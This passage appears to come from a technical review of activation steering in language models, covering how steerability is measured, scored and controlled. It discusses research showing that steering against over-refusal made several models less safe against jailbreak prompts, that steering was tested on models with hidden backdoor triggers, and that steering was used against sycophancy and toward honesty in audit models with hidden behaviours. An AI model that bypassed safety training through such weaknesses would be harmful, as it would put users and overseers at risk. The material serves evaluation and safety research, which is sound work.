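### A larger test of separation

The broadest test so far is by Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

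SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

Here the total variance is the sum of the variances over all dimensions of the activation. The ratio is closely related to d′, but it counts spread in every direction instead of only along v. Its correlation with Tan and colleagues' steerability score was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models.

These figures pool every dataset at every layer, which could have created a correlation if some layers had both better separation and stronger steering. With the average differences between layers removed, the correlation was still 0.74. Separation therefore helps predict which datasets will steer well at a given layer, as well as which layer to use.

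For the personality datasets, they also tested the top half of the ratio alone, which is the squared gap without any allowance for spread:

| Model | Correlation with squared gap | Correlation with SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, the squared gap did not predict steerability, but the ratio predicted it well. Bas and Novak may therefore have found no relationship because they did not divide by the spread, though this is probably not the only reason. When Bhattarai and Alhanai compared ranks instead of raw values in the same model, the squared gap had a correlation of 0.49 with steerability, while Bas and Novak's rank correlation was −0.12. Bas and Novak's use of free text and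 final scores may explain the remaining difference.

Why separation predicts steerability is less certain. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by adding a known concept direction to a random mixture of other directions. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference-in-means vector matched the known direction. This suggests that when separation is good, the vector points in the right direction. But every artificial concept had a single direction by construction, so the simulation can't show how many real concepts do.

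The length of the push is also a problem here, because Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, used the natural length of each vector. A high ratio means that v is long compared with the spread of the activations, so λ = 1 is a relatively large intervention. Some well-separated behaviours may therefore have scored higher because they received a stronger push. Steering every behaviour with a push of the same relative length would show how much of the correlation remains. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions and one way of making vectors.

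### How a choice of concepts can mislead

When concepts differ this much, a paper that tests only a few can reach very different conclusions about a method depending on which ones it includes. Braun and colleagues could have reported that steering moves at least three quarters of prompts in the intended direction if they had tested only their six most steerable behaviours, or that it does no better than chance if they had tested only the six least steerable.

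Researchers often begin with a concept that gives a clear result and then develop their method on it, so published examples can favour steerable concepts even when no one hides failures. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) steers models by changing which of their specialised subnetworks process a token. After religion and money had both responded, it repeated the experiment with nine concepts. Some of these had weaker effects, which also spilled over more into words for other concepts. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor their distinctiveness predicted which concepts would respond.

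A benchmark with many concepts can still mislead if most of them are of one type. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* and had another model judge 1.4 million answers. An answer counted as a success if it showed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently. With difference-in-means vectors, the success rate was 9 to 12% for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, 21 to 30% for habits such as asking a clarifying question, and 20 to 27% for topics and personas. A benchmark of surface features would therefore make the method look about half as effective as a benchmark of personas would.

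These rates average over a wide range of strengths, so they also reflect how wide each concept's usable range is. A concept that steers perfectly at 5 of 45 strengths and fails at the other 40 has a success rate of 11%. Fan and colleagues found that the position and width of the usable range varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts.

The same issue probably explains why the categories rank differently across Bas and Novak's results. In their sweep of coefficients, roles and points of style reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower. But in their comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and roles only 67.1. The ranking seems to depend on which strengths go into the score.

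Tuning the strength separately for each concept avoids penalising concepts whose usable range lies elsewhere, but it doesn't show how well the method works at one shared strength. Suppose one concept steers well at strengths of 2 to 4, another at 6 to 8 and a third at 10 to 12. The method works for all three with separate tuning, but for at most one at any single strength. The separately tuned result is of little use to someone who has a new concept and no labelled examples for tuning.

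Tuning the strength separately for each concept also makes concepts look more alike than they are. If a concept does not respond to steering, its scores at different strengths differ only by chance, and choosing the highest one overstates the effect. Unless researchers measure the chosen strengths again on new prompts, this inflates scores most for the concepts that can't be steered.

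## How much depends on the test prompts and the scoring?

A steering vector can pass one test and fail another at the same strength. Vectors that made four chat models less likely to refuse harmless requests left them about as safe as before on plain harmful requests, but less safe when a harmful request came with a jailbreak, a text written to get around safety training. The scoring also affects which method looks best. In *AxBench*, asking for a concept in the prompt scored more than five times as high as steering with SAE features. Tuning and feature selection explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

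### Three ways to score the same push

Tan and colleagues used the score that takes the least compute, the logit gap between two multiple-choice answers. The model writes no text, so incoherence can't show up, and a bias toward the letter B can look like a change in behaviour.

Even on a single question, the result depends on what researchers measure. If steering raises the probability of the intended letter from 10% to 40%, the logit gap changes by 1.8, but the model's answer under greedy decoding stays the same.

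A second method scores a complete answer that the researchers have written in advance:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

This replaces letters with real sentences, but the model didn't write them. If steering raises an answer's log P from −40 to −30, the answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely, but the model will still almost never write it. The model also reads well-formed text at every step, so its own mistakes can't accumulate.

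They do build up in free text, where the steered model reads its own earlier words. Researchers usually ask a second language model to grade this text. Raj, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol as a blinded judge, one that doesn't know how each answer was produced. The wording of the judge's question matters a great deal. *AxBench* first tried a single question about how well an answer followed the instruction and included the concept, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. The paper therefore used separate questions for the concept and the instruction, and added one about fluency because a steered model could otherwise score well with disconnected relevant words.

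In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), Itamar Pres and colleagues made an early case for stricter testing. They called for test contexts close to the intended use, scores that account for the model's likelihoods, a common scale for different behaviours, and comparisons with baselines. When they re-tested two steering methods on behaviours such as truthfulness and corrigibility, they found some interventions less effective than earlier papers had reported.

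### Control against quality in summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, moved difference-in-means steering to a practical task, summarising conversations, news and scientific articles. They used thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and strengths from −5 to 5. The aim was to change a summary's topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty. For the smallest Llama model on news articles, the average scores were:

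| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering, λ = 1 | Steering, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering and prompting score about the same at a strength of 1. At a strength of 2, steering scores much higher on topic and sentiment, so someone who looked only at these scores would choose the higher strength.

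The results were less favourable for the summaries, whose quality fell substantially in all the models beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. Braun and colleagues describe two stages. First the model invents facts that suit the target, particularly when they steer sentiment. At still higher strengths it repeats words associated with the steering direction. A sentiment classifier cannot penalise invented facts, because they can be as positive as true ones. Measures of repetition can miss them too, since the invented sentences may be fluent.

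In Llama 3B, with steering and prompting combined, readability measures also conflicted with one another above a strength of 2. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 and dropped at 5, when the text became incoherent. Toxicity barely changed until steering was strong enough to badly damage the summary.

Prompting had almost no effect on quality, and in larger models it gave about as much control as steering. Combining the two worked best at moderate steering strengths. In Gemma 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5. The result of comparing steering with prompting therefore depends on the model's size, the steering strength, and whether the evaluation checks factual accuracy.

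### Prompts outside the tuning set

A safety application gives a clearer case of a side effect that the usual tests miss. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five methods in four models. For each, they chose one of five strengths and a token position on 100 validation examples, maximising this difference:

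(compliance with harmless requests) − (compliance with harmful requests)

Safety was part of the selection rule, and every version in the main comparison was also designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The standard checks mostly looked good. General knowledge, mathematics and fluency changed little for most methods, and the models still refused most plain harmful requests. The researchers then put 25 jailbreak texts in front of 100 harmful requests each. The table gives safety scores, where 1 is completely safe, and the range of changes across the five methods:

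| Model | Plain request, unsteered | Change with steering | With jailbreak, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak are much closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for plain harmful requests are. Pushing a model towards answering harmless requests may therefore also push it towards answering jailbroken ones. The results cover only the selected strengths. A weaker push might have kept much of the benefit with a smaller loss of safety, but the selection rule didn't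 take jailbreaks into account, so it couldn't have identified such a strength.

The study also shows a weakness in a common score, the compliance rate, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliant, even a garbled one. One vector, trained to make compliant answers more likely, raised Qwen's compliance with harmless requests by 4 percentage points but cut its MMLU accuracy from 62% to about 33%.

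### From one answer to a conversation

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering that works on single answers also works in a longer exchange. System prompts told a model to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive towards someone in distress, and the researchers used steering to try to restore honesty or compassion. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait and for coherence. The researchers chose the layer, strength and token positions that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at or above 90% of its level in a normal, well-behaved model.

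One study compared ordinary steering, which gives every token the same push, with two selective methods. The selective methods measure where each token's activation lies along the steering direction and push only those on the wrong side of a boundary. On single answers from Llama-3.3-70B, all three methods passed, with honesty scores from about 62 to 77 and coherence scores from about 87 to 89.

The researchers then applied these settings in five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about compassion. Ordinary steering now caused a lot of repetition, within answers and from one turn to the next. The selective methods caused much less and still maintained the trait. A coherence threshold based on single answers could not have caught the repetition between turns, because a fluent and relevant answer can still repeat a sentence from an earlier turn.

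Different outcome measures may also partly explain why two studies of honesty steering seem to disagree. Herbster and colleagues report that it doubled the rate at which hidden behaviours were revealed in the *AuditBench* models, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that it made an auditing agent less successful. Herbster's group describes the task as getting the models to confess, while Sheshadri's agent also had to tell true confessions from false ones. The two groups also used different vectors and steering methods, so scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

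### The prompts that produce the vector

Test prompts are only half of the matter, because a vector also depends on the text from which researchers take the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering procedure and the tests the same and changed only this source. They used three models and 20 targets, including ordinary topics such as coffee, styles such as heavy use of emojis, and refusal. An answer counted as a success if a judge found that it showed the target and was still readable. These are the average success rates:

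| Source text | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source of activations worked more than twice as well as the worst. The best source stops before the model has written anything, while the worst ones contain only text that shows the behaviour. Ye and colleagues explain that the most useful activations come from when the model is about to produce the behaviour. In a follow-up, they wrote prompts that stop just before the target word. One prompt gave examples that all ended in "dog", followed by a sentence about settling down in the evening that stopped at "my". Prompts with both an instruction and examples of this kind gave the best results in all three models.

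Each rate is the highest on a grid of layers and strengths, so the absolute rates are probably too high. But every source had the same grid, and luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.28 between averages over so many targets and methods. The ranking of the sources did vary by model. In Qwen, averaging over the instruction, question and answer did slightly better than the last token of the prompt (0.527 against 0.506).

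This affects rankings of steering methods. A benchmark may compare "difference in means" with "SAE features", but its result for difference in means is specific to the source text it used.

### How *AxBench* ranks the methods

*AxBench* compares methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts come from the labels of SAE features, such as references to rental services or programming syntax. For each concept, the researchers drew ten instructions from a general collection of user requests. They generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering factors from 0.2 to 5, each multiplied by a maximum activation along the direction. They chose the best factor using five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

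The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three category scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A normal answer without the concept would typically get 0, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 0, while an answer with 1 in every category would score 1. An ordinary average would rank the first answer higher, at 1.33, so the best policy would often be not to steer at all.

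The table lists average steering scores, out of 2, beside each method's AUROC for detecting the concept in a text.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and to steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
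| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741. The claim in the paper's subtitle that even simple baselines outperform SAEs holds for prompting, fine-tuning and difference in means. But of the six vector methods that don't use SAEs, only difference in means and ReFT-r1 did better than SAEs, while the other four did worse.

Detection scores predicted steering scores poorly. The probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

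Several features of the set-up favour prompting. A language model wrote the steering prompts, with instructions to include the concept even where it seems out of place, which is almost exactly what the concept score rewards. The relevance score measures only whether the answer is on topic, not whether it is useful. Prompting also has no strength to tune, whereas the vector methods each need a factor chosen from 14 using only five prompts, and that selection is noisy. The noise doesn't inflate the final score, which comes from other prompts, but the chosen factor will often not be the method's best, and this lowers the score more for methods with a narrower usable range.

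Difference in means may also have been at a disadvantage because *AxBench* averaged activations over whole examples in which the response contained the concept but the instruction did not ask for it. The most similar of the six sources in Ye's experiments, the answer-only average, was the weakest.

### Would better tuning rescue SAE steering?

The low SAE scores are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. An open replication tried the same kind of steering on Llama-3.1-8B with an Eiffel Tower feature, and tuned the strength much more carefully than is possible in a large benchmark.

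The usable range of strengths was narrow. The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation, or twice the feature's maximum activation, whereas Anthropic had used ten times the maximum for the bridge. The usable range also depended on the prompt. At a coefficient of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but showed no obvious effect when asked for business ideas. At 11, it clearly mentioned the tower in its business ideas, but produced repetitive gibberish when asked who it was.

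With the best coefficient, 400 answers averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages is 1.00, but the harmonic means of the individual answers averaged 0.44, because many answers did well on one criterion and got zero on another. Averaging each criterion before combining them can therefore more than double the score for the same answers.

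Clamping the feature instead of adding a fixed amount increased mentions of the Eiffel Tower without harming the other scores. A lower sampling temperature and a mild penalty for repeated words made the text more fluent. *AxBench* left out such penalties on the grounds that ordinary users don't apply them. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, with separately optimised strengths, brought only a small further improvement.

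The result for clamping contradicts *AxBench*, where clamping scored 0.088 and addition 0.165. This disagreement may have more to do with the experiments than with clamping itself. On tokens where a feature is inactive, the two methods produce the same push for the same factor, so a large difference between them is surprising. But all 14 of the factors *AxBench* used for addition were 5 or lower, while seven of the 14 for clamping were higher, up to 100. This left clamping with fewer values in the range where steering usually works. In the smaller Gemma model, *AxBench* also used SAEs trained on the base version to steer the instruction-tuned one. That mismatch might hurt clamping more, because clamping relies on the SAE to measure the feature on every token. In the larger model, at layer 31, the two methods were close, at 0.120 and 0.140.

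Careful tuning of one well-chosen feature left most of the gap between SAE steering and prompting in place. SAE steering scored 0.44 in the Eiffel Tower experiment (before the later improvements), compared with 0.165 in *AxBench*. But prompting also scored much higher in the Eiffel Tower experiment, at 1.67 compared with 0.894, probably because a famous landmark is an easier target than many SAE labels and because the model and judge were different. SAE steering therefore reached 26% of the prompting score in the Eiffel Tower experiment and 18% in *AxBench*.

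The gap between difference in means and SAEs is much smaller. Difference in means led by 0.074 points out of 2 and won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half a win. At layer 31 of the larger model, it won only 52.2%. Better strengths or better features could plausibly put SAEs ahead.

### Choosing better features

Some of the deficit may come from the features themselves. *AxBench* relied on automatic labels and acknowledges that these often describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Dana Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select features by their effect on the model's output.

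Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested that method and one of their own on 90 SAEs, which they trained on three models. Their method amplifies a feature and measures the change in

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

where the sum covers the k most probable next tokens. They keep the features for which C changes most in either direction. With the scoring rule from *AxBench*, the average steering score rose from 0.15 without selection to 0.26 with Arad's method and 0.34 with the new one. The paper describes this as a 52.52% improvement over Arad's method. That figure seems to be the difference between the two methods' gains over unselected features, about 128% and 75%. Compared directly, the new scores are about 30% higher.

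Selecting features doubles the score, but it also changes the test. The unselected score covers all 100 sampled concepts for each SAE, while the selected score covers only those whose features passed. Dropping the concepts that don't steer raises the average even if steering works no better for the rest. Wang and colleagues also kept whichever group of features steered best for each SAE, which adds some luck to the result. A selected score of 0.34 is above the 0.239 for difference in means, but difference in means was scored on every concept in its test. A fair comparison would score it on the same selected concepts.

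Selecting features is still useful for finding a few that work, but it helps less when someone needs a particular concept and its feature has failed the screen.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

The 90-SAE study was mainly designed to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. To measure interpretability, the study had a language model describe each feature from example texts and then predict which new texts would activate it. The interpretability score is the accuracy of those predictions.

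Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and the steering score was 0.298, which means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative for those with the most active features per token.

The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from feature selection was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best. The correlation doesn't quite support this, because it uses the percentage gain rather than the score after selection. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, both gain 100%, but the second still scores twice as high. Interpretability could therefore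 be unrelated to the gain and still predict which SAE scores higher after selection.

Noise in the steering score would also weaken any correlation. The study split its instructions into two sets of five, as *AxBench* did, and tested only six steering factors. The safest reading is that a clear label is weak evidence that a feature will steer well, and almost no evidence of how much researchers will gain by choosing among features.

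### A comparison at the default strength

Commercial steering tools often choose the strength for the user. Auto Steer, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, starts from a request such as "be funny". It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them and sets the values of those features. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared Auto Steer with adding the request to the prompt. The study tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's written reasoning for behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

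| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer scores highest on behaviour in both models but not on the other two measures, and the paper recommends prompting as the best overall balance. But in the 70B model, prompting raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, so its perfect record on quality partly reflects how little it changed the model's behaviour.

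The test questions also affect these averages. Academic questions already produce formal and analytical answers, and "professional" scored 4.9 out of 5 without any request for it. Such behaviours can hardly increase, so they lower the average effect. Humour started at 1.0 and steering increased it substantially, but in the 8B model only 32.2% of the humorous answers were correct and their coherence averaged 1.4.

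Sprejer and colleagues describe the loss of quality as a fundamental trade-off, but they tested only the vendor's default strength, so their results are evidence about that setting alone. They acknowledge that a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy and that the default may have been too strong for the smaller model.

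## How can a concept's effect be told apart from the effect of any strong push?

A vector labelled "honesty" can raise a model's honesty score for reasons that have little to do with honesty. The push may disrupt the model in a way that happens to raise the score, or the vector may encode another difference between the training examples, such as the word "No". Researchers try to rule out these explanations by repeating the experiment with control vectors, but the conclusion can depend on which controls they choose. In one audit, a vector against flattery had a larger effect than any of 320 random directions, but four vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had even larger effects. In a replication of an Anthropic safety test, a vector about where someone put a book reportedly changed a model's behaviour about as much as a vector meant to stop the model from noticing the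 test.

### What a random direction can rule out

Comparing a steered model with the unsteered one shows only that the push changed something. The usual next step is a random direction. The researcher draws thousands of random numbers, scales the resulting vector to the length of the steering vector, and adds it at the same layer and tokens. If behaviour changes just as much, there is no reason to credit the concept. (In the steering-grid study, random pushes narrowed Qwen's vocabulary as much as a chosen feature did.)

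*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Anthropic had found that a probe built from a few simple questions could detect such behaviour. When Harabor and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models along a direction built from the same questions, it was no better than random directions at switching the backdoors off. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user looking for a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

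Random pushes can also move a score consistently one way. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues had the open model OLMo-3.1-32B write long stories, and a second language model marked the main events in each. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be social, meaning a change in the relations between characters. They then steered along the probe's direction throughout each story, with 100 stories per condition. At strength 16, positive steering raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points and negative steering lowered it by 24. At strength 32, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33. But steering along a random direction of the same length also lowered the share at both strengths.

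The scoring may be part of the reason. A story with no identifiable events counted as zero, so a push that damages the stories tends to lower the score whatever its direction. Comparing with the unsteered model would then make negative steering look too strong and positive steering too weak. When Jung and colleagues used the random push as the baseline, steering still moved OLMo's score in both directions. In Gemma, positive and negative steering both lowered the share of social events at high strengths, and much of the text became incoherent. A study that had tried only negative steering could have reported this drop as control over the plot.

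Jung and colleagues used one random direction as a control, which is a weak baseline. A useless steering vector is in effect another random direction, so it has an even chance of beating one control but only a 1 in 321 chance of beating all 320 if that many are used.

Even a comparison with 320 random directions is a weak test. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for a model like Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. A random direction is therefore almost perpendicular to the steering vector and to most other directions the model might use. Outperforming random directions doesn't show that the steering vector is better than some other meaningful direction.

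### Equal length, unequal disturbance

Matching the length of the control has another weakness, because later layers respond strongly to a change in some directions and hardly at all to an equally long change in others. A vector could have a larger effect than its random controls just because it lies in a sensitive direction.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, an audit procedure for steering vectors, match the effect on the model's output instead. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

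KL = Σ p(z) × log(p(z) / q(z))

where p(z) is the probability of token z without steering and q(z) its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. For scale, moving a choice between two tokens from 50:50 to 71:29 gives a divergence of about 0.1.

The divergence budget, κ, is the average KL on a set of neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For every direction, real or control, the researchers search for the coefficient c that puts κ between 0.09 and 0.11. They do this before looking at any behaviour scores, so the search can't favour the real vector. For small pushes,

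κ ≈ ½ × c² × vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in each direction (the Fisher information), and vᵀFv is this sensitivity along v.

Suppose two directions of length 1 have sensitivities of 0.01 and 0.0001. At c = 10, the first produces a divergence of 0.5 and the second only 0.005, although the pushes are equally long. To reach κ = 0.1, the first needs a coefficient of about 4.5 and the second about 45. With the budget fixed, the formula for the behaviour becomes

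change in behaviour ≈ √(2κ) × (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

where g is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Two vectors with the same κ can then differ only in how much they move the behaviour for a given amount of general disturbance, which is what a test of specificity should compare.

The budget depends on which prompts count as neutral. A vector that barely affects those prompts gets a large coefficient, so it could end up much longer than its controls when applied to the prompts being studied. The extra length may be fair because the vector is selective, but matching on divergence could also hide a very large push. Reporting the length as well as the divergence would let readers see how large the push was.

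### Shuffling the labels

A random direction also differs from a steering vector in how it was made. The steering vector is an average over particular sentences, and any average over those sentences might affect the model. To test this, researchers keep the sentences and scramble the labels. They flip a coin for each training pair to decide whether to reverse its difference dᵢ (positive minus negative activation), and average the results:

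v_shuffled = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Luo and colleagues applied this control to a difference-in-means vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scored the gap between the logits of two answers on 128 items. The vector widened the gap by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 320 random directions, 320 directions drawn from the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most, and 320 shuffled-label vectors, all on the same divergence budget:

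| Control | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls that beat the vector | Adjusted p-value | Cosine with the vector of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The vector failed the shuffled-label test at the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, though it would have passed at the more common threshold of 0.05.

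The four shuffled vectors that beat the original had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close copies of the vector they were supposed to test. In the extreme case where all pairs differ by exactly the same vector d, if the coin reverses 40 of 100 pairs, the average is 0.2d. Scaling that up to the divergence budget turns it back into the original. If the coin reverses more than half the pairs, the result is the exact opposite of the original.

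Real pairs agree only partly. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the original vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A is the typical share of a pair's difference that lies along the vector. It predicted a spread of 0.61 for this vector, and the measured spread was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. Since steering tends to work best when the pairs agree, as Braun and colleagues found, this control is hardest to beat for the concepts that steer most reliably.

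The four stronger controls are therefore weak evidence against the vector. They don't show that the labels were irrelevant, because most shuffled vectors did worse and those that did better had largely recovered the original direction by chance. But the audit doesn't show that the vector is special either. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the vector and calculated each group's average effect:

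| Cosine with the vector | Effect, as a share of the vector's own |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 had nearly three quarters of the effect. Many different directions would have passed as an "anti-sycophancy vector" if someone had compared them only with random ones. (The groups mix three kinds of control, and this comparison was not part of the original plan.)

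Purely random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the vector's effect. Subtracting this average doesn't isolate the effect of the vector's direction. If any push added 1.12 and the vector's direction added the other 3.11, the reversed vector would change the score by 1.12 − 3.11 = −1.99. It actually changed the score by −3.90, almost the mirror image of the original effect. Most of the vector's effect therefore depends on its direction, even though neighbouring directions share that effect.

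The audit also required the vector to beat its controls on the prompts that responded worst, but the vector failed against all three control families. The seventh-lowest of the 128 changes was −1.5, so at least seven items moved clearly the wrong way. Luo and colleagues had not measured how easily this test detects a real difference, and they treat the failure as inconclusive.

### Can any vector pass, and what has it learned?

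A strict audit is informative only if a genuine vector can pass it. Luo and colleagues later ran the full test on a vector for switching from English to French, where the concept's effect is hard to doubt. It passed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passing results still passed when the assumption that labels are interchangeable within a pair was slightly relaxed.

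The shuffled controls in these tests were probably easier to beat than those in the sycophancy audit, because this time the researchers reversed exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16. In the extreme case where all pairs differ by the same vector, the reversed pairs exactly cancel the rest, so the shuffled vector is zero rather than a scaled copy of the original. The French result shows that a strong vector can pass this version of the audit, but not that one could have passed the earlier version. Reversing exactly half of the pairs also seems an easy way to improve shuffled-label controls in general.

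Shuffling the labels cannot detect a confound that always accompanies them. In the training pairs, the truthful answer began with "No" and the untruthful one with "Yes", so reversing a pair switches both truthfulness and the opening word. A vector for disagreeing with people would therefore beat the shuffled controls as easily as a vector for telling the truth.

Luo and colleagues therefore tested 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong about the fact and once with a user who was right. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways, which made four comparisons. Steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four, so testing only mistaken users would have made it look successful. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as we would expect if the vector mostly encouraged disagreement. In free text, however, human raters found that steering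 made DeepSeek state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without a loss for users who were right. In Qwen, the gain for mistaken users was only 2 points.

### Another real concept, at the same length

Shuffled and random vectors may fail to change the behaviour because they don't represent any concept. A stricter control uses a vector for a real concept that should not affect the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) included such a control in a broader test of whether steering recreates activations that the model produces naturally.

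Researchers gave a model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. Scrambled prompts paired the same words incorrectly, so that "dog" might go with "gato". The researchers built a vector for the task by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts, then added it while the model processed scrambled prompts to see whether it restored the right answer.

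The study compared this vector with the natural change, which is the difference between the model's activations on the correct and scrambled prompts at the same layer. In the table, an effect of 1 equals the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations into the final token at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
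|---|---|---|
| Task vector at its tuned strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Length of that push, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Task vector, shortened to the natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Random direction, as long as the tuned push | 0.18 | between −0.32 and 0.09 |
| Three other directions, as long as the tuned push | 0.61 to 0.67 | between −0.32 and 0.09 |

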